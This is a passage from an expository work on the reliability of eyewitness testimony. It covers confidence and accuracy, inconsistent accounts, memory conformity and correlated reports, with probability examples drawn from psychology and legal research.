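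The exonerations are not a fair sample of crimes either. Kothari reports that fewer than one crime in ten has DNA evidence available. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) explain in *Convicting with confidence* that DNA is especially useful in sexual assaults by strangers, and in these cases the victim has often identified someone. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)* lists 130 people wrongly convicted of murder, and mistaken identification played a part in only 40 of those cases, or 31 per cent. If it played a part in about 70 per cent of all the exonerations, the share for crimes other than murder must be around nine in ten.

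The exonerations also leave out mistakes that the police caught in time and wrongful convictions that nobody has discovered. Berkowitz and colleagues add that no database records how many arrests or trials depend on eyewitnesses. The exonerations therefore show that sincere mistakes can survive an investigation and a trial, but not how often witnesses make them.

### Witnesses to real crimes

In some crimes, researchers can check what witnesses said. In *A Case Study of Eyewitness Memory of a Crime*, Yuille and Cutshall (1986) studied a shooting outside a Canadian gun shop in which a robber seriously wounded the owner and the owner shot the robber dead. The police had interviewed 21 witnesses, and 13 agreed to speak to the researchers four to five months later. About four-fifths of the details they gave were correct, and their accuracy had changed little since the police interviews. The researchers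 also asked misleading questions, such as one about a nonexistent broken headlight, and most witnesses were not misled. Those who reported the most stress were more accurate than the others, but they had also been more closely involved.

Thirteen volunteers who saw one dramatic event are a small sample to generalize from. But *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory* (Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, 2018) cites similar results from studies that checked witnesses' reports against security camera footage. In eight assaults, victims and bystanders were both right about 96 per cent of the details, most of which concerned what people did. Witnesses to armed robberies in Oslo were right about 87 per cent of the robbers' features that could be checked. The worst result came from the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh, where only 58 per cent of the features that 29 witnesses reported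 were correct. This was probably because the witnesses had talked to one another before the police interviewed them.

Wixted and colleagues argue from this evidence that eyewitness memory should be treated like DNA evidence. Careless handling can contaminate a DNA sample, but nobody concludes that DNA is inherently unreliable. In their view, memory is also reliable if it is uncontaminated and investigators test it properly.

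The camera studies support this view for most details, but they measure accuracy, which witnesses can raise by leaving out what they are unsure of. Many accounts can also contain errors even when average accuracy is high. If each feature in a description has an 87 per cent chance of being right and the errors are independent, a description of ten features will contain at least one mistake about three times in four. Two good witnesses can therefore easily contradict each other.

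### When confidence predicts accuracy

For decades most psychologists advised against judging a statement by how sure the witness is. Smith and colleagues asked their 96 students 38 questions about the accident, and how confident they were in each answer. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.14 when comparing different witnesses, and 0.17 when comparing different answers from the same witness. Some American courts came to similar conclusions. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Georgia advised judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider a witness's certainty.

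Wixted and Wells think the correlation between confidence and accuracy is the wrong measure for a juror, who wants to know how often witnesses this confident are right. Accuracy can differ greatly between confident and unconfident witnesses even when the correlation is modest. In three older experiments that they reanalysed, the correlation averaged 0.37, yet the least confident identifications of a suspect were right 61 per cent of the time and the most confident 97 per cent.

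They then combined 15 laboratory studies that used fair line-ups and asked about confidence within five minutes. The table below gives the results for the lowest and highest confidence levels, with the likelihood ratios they imply. The last column applies these ratios to a police force where only 35 per cent of suspects in line-ups are guilty, as Wixted and Mickes estimate for Houston.

| Confidence in picking the suspect | Correct if half of suspects are guilty | Likelihood ratio | Correct if 35% are guilty |
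|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 63.7% | 1.8 | 49% |
| 90–100% | 97.1% | 33 | 95% |

One confident identification therefore has about as much weight as six hesitant ones from independent witnesses. The percentages leave out witnesses who picked a filler. Leaving them out is reasonable when judging whether an identified suspect is guilty, but it makes memory look more accurate than it is. In one of the 15 studies, by Brewer and Wells, the most confident of the witnesses who picked someone were right only 85 per cent of the time when filler picks were counted as mistakes.

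Confidence also helps show which details are accurate, though less strongly. Three months after an armed robbery at a supermarket, researchers asked nine of the main witnesses to rate their confidence in each thing they remembered. Wixted and colleagues calculate from the results that 61 per cent of the low-confidence details were correct, compared with 85 per cent of the high-confidence ones. In a laboratory study, statements that began with a phrase like "I think" were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for plain assertions. Smith and colleagues got less encouraging results, but their students had to choose between two answers to every question and got only 63 per cent right, so many of their answers were probably guesses.

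The best evidence from real line-ups comes from a study of 348 conducted by Houston police, in which the officer in charge did not know who the suspect was. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and one of the five fillers 17 times. If an innocent suspect is no more likely to be picked by mistake than any one filler, then about three of the 72 suspects (17/5) were innocent, and 96 per cent of the confident identifications of suspects were correct. That percentage would be too high if the innocent suspects looked more like the culprits than the fillers did, but Wixted and Mickes found no sign of this bias when they used a statistical model that allowed for it.

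Psychologists still disagree about how reliable confident identifications are when the witness had a very poor view. In Ayala's experiment, 89 per cent of confident identifications from 210 feet were correct, but in an experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues, only 63 per cent of those from 20 metres were. Wixted and Mickes emphasise that the second experiment produced just 19 such identifications among 1,194 people, and suggest that witnesses who had a bad view usually know it and demand a closer match before they say they are sure. That would make confident mistakes uncommon, but it would not help a defendant picked by one of the few witnesses who were sure.

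Moore and colleagues conclude from their virtual-reality experiment that high confidence did not predict accuracy, even when witnesses had a longer view. However, their evidence for this comes from the children, because too few adults were highly confident to plot the relationship. Skill at recognising faces also matters. In research cited by Berkowitz and colleagues, people who were poor at it were right only about 60 per cent of the time when they were completely certain.

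Speed may help to distinguish confident witnesses who are right from those who are mistaken. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) tested 229 people with live showups, in which the witness sees a single suspect in person. They found that identifications were more likely to be correct when they were both confident and fast.

### Confidence at the trial

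All of these figures concern a witness's confidence at the first test, but a jury usually hears about that confidence much later. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently told a North Carolina court that Ronald Cotton had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA cleared him. When Thompson first saw his photograph, she had hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her choice, and she grew surer. By 2000 she remembered the first identification differently, writing, "I was completely confident. I was sure."

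Experiments reproduce this change easily. Telling a mistaken witness something like "Good, you identified the suspect" makes the witness much more confident. The witness also remembers having been more confident before the remark and having had a better view. The effect is smaller for witnesses who were right, so praise narrows the difference in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses. Witnesses who deny that the remark influenced them change as much as those who admit it.

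Each time a witness sees the suspect, whether in a photograph, at a hearing or in court, the suspect's face becomes more familiar, even if the suspect is innocent. The witness may mistake this familiarity for a memory of the crime. Preparing for cross-examination can also make a false memory more vivid.

Wixted and colleagues argue that the exonerations support early testing. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied the trials of 161 people whom witnesses wrongly identified, and in every trial the witnesses were confident. Wixted and colleagues report that 57 per cent of these cases included information about confidence at the first test, and in all of those the witness was at best unsure.

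Berkowitz and colleagues, including Garrett, dispute this reading in their reply. Only 34 of the 161 trials (21 per cent) had a witness who admitted having been unsure at first. The 57 per cent also includes witnesses who had first picked someone else or nobody, and others who had said they never saw the culprit's face. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what witnesses recalled at the trial, since recordings of the whole identification procedure existed in only four cases.

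The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. A witness who first picked a filler had not confidently identified the defendant, so an early test gave a warning in many of these cases. But no one knows how confident the witnesses were in the other 43 per cent. Hardly anyone recorded confidence, so the lack of confident mistakes in the records is weak evidence that witnesses did not make them.

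The first line-up can also come too late to prevent a mistake. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations of all kinds that involved mistaken witnesses, and found that in 46 per cent of them an eyewitness had first drawn suspicion to the innocent person, for instance by describing the culprit or by spotting someone in the street. A shop assistant who has already seen a suspect's photograph in a newspaper may be very confident but wrong, even at a fair line-up.

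Thompson was honest, so a cross-examiner looking for lies would have found none. Knowing that a witness is sincere rules out lying but no other source of error. Suppose that 50 of every 100 witnesses would pick a guilty suspect, and that 12 of every 100 would pick an innocent one, ten by mistake and two out of malice. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. If we could exclude the two liars, who would pick the suspect in either case, the ratio would rise only to 4.8.

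## What inconsistency shows about a witness

A cross-examiner who can't show that a witness lied can still look for places where the witness's account has changed. There are often several, because a witness may tell the story to a patrol officer, a detective, the lawyers on both sides and the court. In a 1991 manual on cross-examination, J. L. Glissan advises advocates to exploit a true inconsistency, or one they can "manufacture". The tactic is fair if people who change their story are less likely to be right. Whether they are depends on the kind of change, and on whether the doubt concerns only the changed detail or everything else the witness said.

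### Contradictions, omissions and late additions

Suppose a witness tells the police a few minutes after a robbery that the robber was clean-shaven and carried an umbrella. At the trial, the witness contradicts this statement by saying that the robber had a beard. The witness also omits the umbrella and mentions a red scarf for the first time. Psychologists call such a late addition reminiscence.

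Only the contradiction proves that the witness made a mistake. The robber cannot have been both clean-shaven and bearded, so at least one of the two statements is false, though not necessarily the later one. The umbrella and the scarf may both have been real. Lawyers still attack late additions, arguing that memory fades and nobody should remember more after several months than after ten minutes.

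Official jury instructions in the United States allow jurors to take such changes into account. Under New York's standard instructions for criminal trials, jurors may consider whether a witness's statements at the trial are "inconsistent with each other" or conflict with what the witness said before. The instructions for federal criminal trials in the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states including Ohio and Michigan, also mention a witness who earlier "failed to say or do something". Failing to mention a scarf before the trial can therefore count against a witness who describes it in court.

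### What police officers, lawyers and jurors believe

Brewer, Potter and colleagues (1999), in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy*, asked potential jurors which behaviours in the witness box suggest inaccurate testimony. The jurors considered a conflict with the witness's earlier statements the strongest sign. Potter and Brewer (1999), in *Perceptions of witness behaviour-accuracy relationships held by police, lawyers and mock-jurors*, put similar questions to 67 detectives, 41 lawyers and 119 mock jurors, and all three groups took inconsistency as a strong sign of error.

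These beliefs can affect verdicts. In *Effects of inconsistencies in eyewitness testimony on mock-juror decisionmaking*, Berman (1995) showed 300 people a 35-minute video of a bank robbery trial, an experiment also published in Berman and Cutler (1996). The main evidence was testimony from a bank teller who had identified the defendant. The video had four versions, which differed only in how the teller answered four questions under cross-examination. One question was whether the robber wore any jewellery, and in every version the teller ended up saying that he wore a gold chain.

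When the teller's account was consistent, 69 per cent of the viewers voted to convict. When the defence lawyer pointed out that the teller had never mentioned the chain and three other details before, 37 per cent did. When the teller had contradicted earlier statements, 20 per cent did. It made no difference whether the teller had made those statements before the trial or a few minutes earlier in court. Students and members of the public reacted similarly. Berman suggests that people may have excused the late additions more readily because an earlier interviewer might not have asked about those details.

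The effect may be smaller in real trials, because the teller's testimony dominated a short case and the viewers gave their verdicts without discussing them. Two earlier experiments found that contradictions had no significant effect on verdicts. In a third, contradictions did have an effect, and those about minor details had as much effect as those about important ones. The robbery was fictional, so the mock jurors' verdicts can't be compared with a correct one, and these results don't show that the jurors were wrong to be suspicious.

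### How often the changed details are wrong

Researchers can check accuracy if they know exactly what the witnesses saw. Gilbert and Fisher (2006) showed 192 people a video of a mock crime and interviewed each of them twice. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (2015), Krix, Sauerland and colleagues showed 84 German police students a two-minute film of a wallet being stolen. About half an hour later, and again after a week, the students wrote down what they remembered. Krix and colleagues also asked 81 Dutch detectives, who had worked for the police for almost 20 years on average, to estimate how accurate the students had been.

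| Kind of detail | Correct, Gilbert and Fisher | Correct, Krix and colleagues | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both accounts | 95% | 92% | 55% |
| Only in the first account | 93% | 86% | 38% |
| Only in the second account | 87% | 86% | 29% |
| Contradictory | 49% | 40% | 25% |

A contradiction is therefore good evidence against the detail it concerns. When students in the German experiment contradicted themselves, their second version was right only 40 per cent of the time. Late additions were more than twice as accurate as these second versions, and no less accurate than details that students mentioned at first and later left out. The detectives had expected late additions to be almost as unreliable as contradictions.

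Nearly half of the detectives said they distrusted new details because these come from outside sources, such as the press, other witnesses or the police. They were wrong about these students, but their concern may be more justified in real investigations, where a witness has months to read about the case. A laboratory study in which nobody gives the witnesses false information can show how accurate late additions are when they come from memory, but not how many of the additions in a courtroom come from other sources.

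Memory alone can produce many late additions. In Gilbert and Fisher's experiment, 189 of the 192 witnesses added at least two details in the second interview. Questions act as cues, so a different question can bring back something the first one missed. Witnesses added about ten details on average when the second interview used different cues, and about six when it used the same ones. New details made up 36 per cent of the second account when the German students had first written a simple free description, but only 19 per cent when they had first completed a detailed questionnaire. The number of late additions therefore depends partly on how thorough the first interview was, which is not the witness's fault.

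Accounts of real and very serious events also change. *Inconsistency in trauma reporting* describes a study of health workers who lived through the Beirut port explosion. When researchers asked them the same questions about traumatic experiences at different times, 72 per cent answered inconsistently. About half of this group reported more trauma than before, and the other half reported less. Nobody could check which answers were true, but if inconsistency were enough to discredit a witness, we would have to disbelieve most of the health workers.

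### Whether a changeable witness is less accurate overall

A juror who has heard about the beard must also decide whether to believe what the same witness says about the gun and the getaway car. This question concerns the whole testimony, and the evidence on it is less clear.

Brewer and colleagues showed people a film of a robbery and interviewed them twice, two weeks apart. They measured consistency in several ways, including counting contradictions and calculating how far the two accounts agreed. No single measure explained more than 10 per cent of the variation in overall accuracy, a correlation of about 0.32. If both consistency and accuracy follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that about 60 per cent of the more consistent half of the witnesses would also be in the more accurate half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

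Even this overstates the link for the purpose lawyers have in mind. Overall accuracy includes the contradictory details, which are often wrong, so witnesses with many contradictions are bound to score worse. Krix and colleagues found that overall accuracy fell as the number of contradictions rose, with a correlation of −0.50. When they left out the contradictory details, the correlation shrank to −0.32. The number of late additions had practically no relation to accuracy, with a correlation of −0.03.

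Gilbert and Fisher's witnesses contradicted themselves too rarely for a separate analysis, so the researchers counted contradictions and late additions together. The witnesses with the most inconsistencies (12 to 18 each) were accurate on 94 per cent of the details they gave both times, compared with 96 per cent for those with six or fewer.

Psychologists at the University of Illinois found a clearer connection in 2016, using much simpler material. In one experiment 77 students looked at 60 pictures of everyday objects, and in another 150 students studied 40 objects on a table. Both groups listed everything they could remember, then did so again a few minutes later. Items on both lists were more likely to be correct than items on only one, and items added to the second list were no less likely to be correct than items dropped from it. This agrees with the crime studies. But students who were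 more inconsistent were also less accurate about the items they listed both times, with a correlation of −0.76 for the pictures and −0.46 for the objects on the table.

The Illinois researchers attribute the link to differences in how sure people want to be before they report something. Guessing makes people less accurate, and it also makes them less consistent because a guess that comes to mind on one occasion may not come to mind on the next. Experiments with crime films support this explanation, since witnesses told to answer only when certain were more accurate and more consistent than those told to guess.

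The two groups of studies disagree less than it first appears. A few students with extreme results strongly influenced the Illinois correlations, which were only −0.30 and −0.23 without them. The second was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accepted synonyms and misspellings as correct answers. The remaining relationship is about as strong as the one Krix and colleagues found for contradictions. In *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, Helm and Chen (2025) summarize the current view as holding that an inconsistency reveals "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the other statements, though for contradictions "little" fits the evidence better than "nothing".

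The difference in material may account for some of the remaining gap. Scoring a list is easy, but a researcher scoring a description of a crime has to decide whether "trousers" followed by "jeans" is a repetition or an addition, and such decisions can obscure a weak relationship. A crime also involves very different things to remember, and a witness who was watching the gun may know a lot about it but very little about the robber's beard. Brewer and colleagues scored descriptions of the robber, the robber's actions, the bystanders, the bystanders' actions and the objects separately, and found that accuracy in one category did not predict accuracy in the others.

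More consistent witnesses can even be less accurate. In another experiment, witnesses first questioned two weeks after an event were more consistent but less accurate than those first questioned within half an hour. A consistent description is also weak evidence that the witness can pick out the right person. Berman cites an analysis of 612 attempts to identify eight people from photographs, in which the correlation between consistent descriptions and correct identifications averaged only 0.10.

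All these results come from cooperative volunteers who had no reason to lie and faced no cross-examination. They also rarely contradicted themselves. In the German experiment, contradictions made up about 3 per cent of the second account, so the research provides little evidence about a witness who contradicts half of an earlier statement.

### Wrong about one thing, so wrong about the rest

The legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* means "false in one thing, false in everything". The American jurist John Henry Wigmore wrote more cautiously, in an influential treatise on evidence, that a witness who is wrong about one point is "capable of making an error upon other points". This is true of every witness, so a lawyer who wants to discredit the rest of the testimony needs to show that the witness made a mistake, that the mistake came from a general fault in the witness's memory or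 honesty, and that this fault makes the other statements too unreliable to use.

A contradiction or security footage showing that the witness was wrong is enough to establish a mistake, but an omission or a late addition is not. The mock jurors who turned against the teller for mentioning the gold chain late had no proof that any of the testimony was false.

The premise about a general fault is much weaker. If mistakes usually came from a generally poor memory, witnesses who were wrong about the robber's clothes would also tend to be wrong about the robber's actions, but Brewer and colleagues found no such pattern. The modest correlations in the other studies suggest that some witnesses are generally more careless than others, but that most mistakes have more specific causes, such as a bad view of one object or a misleading question about it.

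Even a witness with a general fault may be worth hearing. Suppose that half of all witnesses are good and get 95 per cent of details right, while the other half are poor and get 70 per cent right. A detail from an unknown witness then has an 82.5 per cent chance of being right. If a camera shows that the witness got one detail wrong, the probability that the witness is good falls from 50 to 14 per cent, because poor witnesses make six times as many mistakes. But the witness's next detail still has a 74 per cent chance of being right.

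The jury also needs to know how many details anyone has checked. If the camera covered ten details and the witness got nine right, the probability that the witness is good rises to 72 per cent, assuming each witness's mistakes are independent of one another. The next detail then has an 88 per cent chance of being right, up from before the check. If a cross-examiner mentions only the one mistake, the jury will estimate the witness's reliability far too low.

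The maxim is more reasonable when the falsehood was a lie. A witness who lies about one point has a motive, and the same motive may apply to other points that affect the outcome of the case. A juror therefore has to know why the witness said something false before using the maxim.

### Mistakes that come from misinformation

According to an argument in the philosophy of testimony, jurors are likely to overreact to mistakes that come from the misinformation effect. Suppose that a witness to a car accident wrongly reports a stop sign because a police officer's question mentioned one. A juror who learns of the mistake may conclude that the witness is lying or remembers little about the accident. Both conclusions would be false. The witness was trying to tell the truth, and the officer's question had nothing to do with the colour of the car or which driver was speeding. If the juror's confidence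 in those details drops from, say, 90 per cent to 10, the jury is less likely to reach the right verdict.

The argument also assumes that people store the gist of an event separately from its details, and that the gist lasts longer. People who study a list of words such as "dough", "flour" and "butter" often say afterwards that they saw "bread", which was not on the list. They remembered what the list was about and used that to fill in a word. A witness can similarly be wrong about the sign but right about who caused the accident.

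Psychologists usually want jurors to learn about the misinformation effect so that they will trust witnesses less. This argument gives the opposite reason for telling them about it, that they might otherwise trust a mistaken witness too little. To apply the lesson properly, jurors would also need to know which details someone had suggested to the witness.

The argument's weak point in practice is that misinformation leaves the rest of the testimony credible only if there is some reason to think the misinformation was confined to one detail. An officer who suggested the stop sign may have suggested other things, and witnesses who talk to one another can pass on many errors at once, as the witnesses to Anna Lindh's murder probably did. The argument also assumes that jurors lower their confidence in everything the witness said. Mock jurors do convict less often after hearing about inconsistencies,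 but a verdict does not measure how much they still believe the witness about other details, such as the colour of the car.

### Asking why the witness said it

*Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation* (Jellema, 2022) proposes a more general way to judge testimony, by comparing possible explanations of why the witness made a particular statement. Suppose a police report states that a robber wore a red shirt. The witness may have seen the shirt clearly and described it correctly. The witness may also have misremembered the colour because of stress or be trying to frame someone, or the officer may have written the statement down wrongly. The report deserves trust if the shirt was red according to the best explanation, and less trust the more plausible the alternatives are.

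Jellema regards this as a practical way to estimate the likelihood ratio. The alternative explanations describe how the report could have come about if the shirt was not red, so they help to estimate how probable a false report was. Jellema considers a witness's past record of telling the truth less useful, because hardly anyone has such a record and an honest person with good eyesight can still be mistaken about something they saw in the dark.

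The method also works for the gold chain that the teller first mentioned in court. If nobody had asked about jewellery before, the chance that the teller would mention a chain at the trial might be 30 per cent if the robber wore one and 3 per cent if he did not, a likelihood ratio of 10. If a newspaper had printed a photograph of the defendant wearing a gold chain, the chances might be 40 per cent and 20 per cent, a ratio of only 2. The weight of the late addition therefore depends on facts that a lawyer could look up in the record of the first interview and in the newspaper.

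Fisher, Vrij and Leins (2013) point out in *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* that good liars often simply repeat what they said before, and so may be more consistent than people who are telling the truth. Conversely, an innocent suspect who honestly corrects a mistaken alibi may arouse suspicion by contradicting their earlier statement, according to *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*.

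Jellema recommends making each explanation as specific as possible, because a specific explanation is easier to test. It is hard to check the bare suggestion that a witness is lying, but if the suggestion is that the witness claims to have been at home to hide their presence at the crime scene, investigators can look for their fingerprints at the scene. However, a detailed story can sound more convincing while being less probable, because a witness cannot be more likely to be lying for one particular reason than to be lying at all. Jellema also concedes that nobody has said very precisely what makes one explanation better than another, so two jurors could follow the method and disagree.

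In an experiment by Helm and Chen, members of the American public judged whether witnesses to a staged laptop theft had identified the right person. People who relied on what the witnesses had said tended to judge more accurately than people who drew inferences from the witnesses' behaviour or how much detail they gave. Jurors who look for explanations may therefore do better starting with how the police questioned the witness than with how the witness comes across in court.

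## When many reports count as few

In the petty-cash story, it would take six weak witnesses to outweigh Chris, provided each had noticed or imagined the theft separately. If five of them had merely repeated what the sixth told them, their six statements together would carry only the weight of one weak report. Real witnesses often talk to each other, rely on the same source, or share a bias or expectation that leads them to the same mistake.

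### What independence requires

Two people who each answer a yes-or-no question correctly five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, even if they are independent. For this reason Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, defines independence by first supposing the claim true and then supposing it false. If H is the claim, R₁ and R₂ are the two reports, and the vertical bar means "given", the reports are independent when both of these equations hold:

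P(R₂ | R₁ and H) = P(R₂ | H)

P(R₂ | R₁ and not H) = P(R₂ | not H)

The second equation, which is easy to forget, concerns shared mistakes. In Clark's line-up figures, a witness picks a guilty suspect 50 per cent of the time and an innocent one 10 per cent of the time. Suppose that most of the innocent suspects whom witnesses pick look like the culprit. Once one witness has picked such a person, a second might have a 50 per cent chance of doing the same. The second witness is then as likely to agree with a mistaken identification as with a correct one, so the second identification has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the odds of guilt were even at the start, the first identification raises the probability to 83 per cent and the second leaves it there instead of raising it to 96, even if the witnesses never met.

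### Witnesses who talk to each other

Timothy McVeigh rented the truck for the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing from a shop where three employees were working. One of them was fairly sure that a second man had come with him. The other two did not describe a second man at first but later remembered him too. The FBI mounted a costly search for this accomplice and now believes he did not exist. The first employee eventually acknowledged he might have been thinking of another customer, and the witnesses admitted they had discussed their memories before investigators questioned them.

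Psychologists call this memory conformity. In *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012) cite two surveys suggesting that witnesses often have such conversations. Among Australian students who had seen a crime alongside others, 86 per cent had discussed it with another witness. In a British survey of witnesses who had just viewed a line-up, most had seen the crime alongside others, and more than half of those had talked about it.

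Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed the two members of each pair videos of the same crime filmed from different angles, so each video contained details that the other did not. Some pairs then discussed what they had seen, while others were not allowed to, and everyone took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71 per cent reported at least one detail that only their partner had seen. An investigator who read both partners' statements would think that two people had observed the detail when only one had. People aged 60 to 80 were no more likely to report their partner's details than people aged 18 to 30.

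Some people conform because they do not want to disagree. In one experiment, participants knowingly gave the same wrong answer as someone else when they thought the results hardly mattered, but did so less often when they thought the police and courts would use them. Others conform because they think the other person is probably right. In another experiment, pairs looked at a storybook of 21 pictures about a crime, but only one member of each pair saw a version with an accomplice. After talking, most pairs agreed about whether there was an accomplice, and they tended to adopt the answer of whoever had been more confident at first. Friends and couples influence each other more than strangers do.

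Deferring to a more confident witness may make a hesitant witness's account more accurate, but it leaves the investigator with fewer independent accounts.

Suppose that Wightman, one of the two listeners in Dealey Plaza, had copied the other listener, McFadden, on half of the shots, chosen at random, and judged the rest for himself. After McFadden said "Depository", Wightman would have said the same 91 per cent of the time if McFadden was right and 59 per cent of the time if he was wrong. The likelihood ratio for Wightman's report that a shot came from the Depository would drop from 4.7 to about 1.55, and its weight would fall by more than 70 per cent, from 0.67 to 0.19.

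Witnesses often cannot set aside what they heard from each other. The 2012 review in the judges' journal Court Review describes an experiment in which people marked where each detail in their own accounts came from. They attributed about half of the details they had borrowed from a partner to the pictures they had seen themselves. In another study, researchers warned some witnesses a week after a discussion that their partner might have misled them. Of these, 28 per cent still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32 per cent of those who received no warning. Warning people immediately after the discussion did not help significantly either. In a further experiment, explicitly telling witnesses to report only what they remembered seeing worked much better but did not eliminate the effect. Interviewing witnesses before they talk is therefore safer than asking them to disregard the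 conversation later.

### The framed butler

People who have never spoken to each other can still depend on a common source. In *Consensus Gentium*, an essay on whether widespread belief in God is evidence that God exists, Kelly (2011) imagines someone who frames a butler for a crime. The police and the public then have plenty of evidence that the butler is guilty, and their belief is sincere and reasonable but false. Their agreement gives the person who planted the evidence no reason to doubt the butler's innocence, since they would have agreed whether or not the butler was guilty.

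Someone who doesn't know about the plot cannot dismiss the community's opinion as easily, but still need not count each believer as separate evidence. When reports depend on the truth only through one source, their combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio that source could supply. Suppose a newspaper is right 80 per cent of the time when a suspect is guilty and 80 per cent of the time when a suspect is innocent. Its report that a suspect is guilty has a likelihood ratio of 4. A thousand readers who know only what the newspaper printed cannot raise that ratio above 4, however firmly they believe the story.

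Independent people can also agree on a falsehood, but only by bad luck. Kelly describes a group whose members all happen to make the same mistake in a difficult calculation. When they compare answers, each should become more confident, because so many people would rarely make the same mistake separately. Their agreement is real but misleading evidence. In the butler's case, the agreement was bound to follow once the evidence was in place, so the number of people who agree adds very little evidence.

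### Shared methods and shared errors

Barnett gives an example in which people have neither talked to each other nor relied on the same source. Dawn judges the sex of chickens from their head movements, and millions of other people judge it from how they strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn concludes that a chicken is female, and everyone else concludes that it is male. One method must have failed for this chicken, and neither is more likely to fail, so both answers are equally probable. The millions of matching answers count as one because anyone who knew one of them could have predicted the rest.

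Most shared errors are less complete than this. If a teacher explains some topics badly, the students will tend to get the same questions wrong without copying, though not every student will get every such question wrong. A formula from statistics shows how quickly even partial dependence reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose that n witnesses estimate a quantity, such as the speed of a car. None of them tends to guess too high or too low in general, their errors are typically of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

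effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of the average, which measures how far the average typically falls from the truth. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because averaging cannot cancel the part of the error that each witness shares with the other n − 1. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

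| Correlation between errors | 10 reports are worth | 100 reports are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between reports is 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of reports is worth more than 2. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in practice, makes a hundred witnesses worth only about nine independent ones.

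The formula is exact for averages but can be badly wrong for yes-or-no reports. Suppose ten witnesses are each right 80 per cent of the time. Half the time they all repeat one person's answer, and otherwise they judge independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5, so they count as 1.8 independent witnesses under the formula, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 12 when all ten say "yes". The correct ratio is only 4.5, hardly more than the ratio of 4 for one witness.

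If nine say "yes" and one says "no", however, they cannot all be repeating the same answer, so they must have judged independently. The ratio is then 4⁸, or about 65,000, so in this example a single dissenter makes the majority's answer much more credible.

### When unanimity weakens the case

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar effect in a model of police line-ups, even though they assumed something had gone wrong only very rarely. They took their figures from an experiment in which witnesses picked the culprit 52 per cent of the time. When the culprit was absent, 80 per cent of witnesses picked somebody. Dividing that figure among the six people in the line-up gives an innocent suspect a 13.3 per cent chance of being picked.

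They then added a small probability that the line-up was biased, for example because the suspect stood out or an officer steered the witnesses. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. The table shows the probability of guilt these figures imply when every witness picks the suspect, assuming even odds of guilt beforehand.

| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | No biased line-ups | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
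|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one line-up in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95 per cent. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

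Ten witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect at only about one in 700 fair line-ups, but they would all pick the suspect at 35 per cent of biased ones, whether or not the suspect was guilty. If one line-up in a hundred is biased, a line-up at which all ten pick the suspect therefore has about an 83 per cent chance of being biased. Identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt, so as bias becomes more likely, the probability of guilt falls back towards the 50 per cent it started from.

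Unanimous testimony is not always suspicious. The probability of guilt falls here only because witnesses at a fair line-up often fail to pick a guilty suspect. If they picked a guilty suspect 95 per cent of the time, unanimity would be normal, and ten identifications would make guilt 99.4 per cent probable even if one line-up in a hundred were biased. Similarly, when thirteen people standing at a junction all report that two cars collided there, their agreement is no reason for suspicion.

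The model also treats bias as all-or-nothing. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that real biases vary in strength and that the police might run the procedure properly for some witnesses but not others. They did not measure how often line-ups are biased, though they suspect the rate is above 1 per cent. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the practical implication that, after a few identifications, checking how the police conducted the line-up can be more useful than finding another witness.

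Gunn and colleagues use a similar model to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court. The court tried most capital cases with 23 judges and, according to the Talmud, acquitted a defendant if all of them found him guilty. In the model, a judge votes to convict 75 per cent of guilty defendants and 14 per cent of innocent ones, but 95 per cent of all defendants if the proceedings are biased. With a 1 per cent chance of bias and even prior odds of guilt, a vote of 18 to 5 makes guilt more than 99.9 per cent probable. A vote of 22 to 1 makes it 79 per cent probable, and a unanimous vote only 59 per cent.

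The Talmud gives a different reason. The court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence, and a unanimous court may have had nobody left to look for them. The judges also discussed cases together, so their votes would not have been independent even in a fair trial.

### Whether followers add anything

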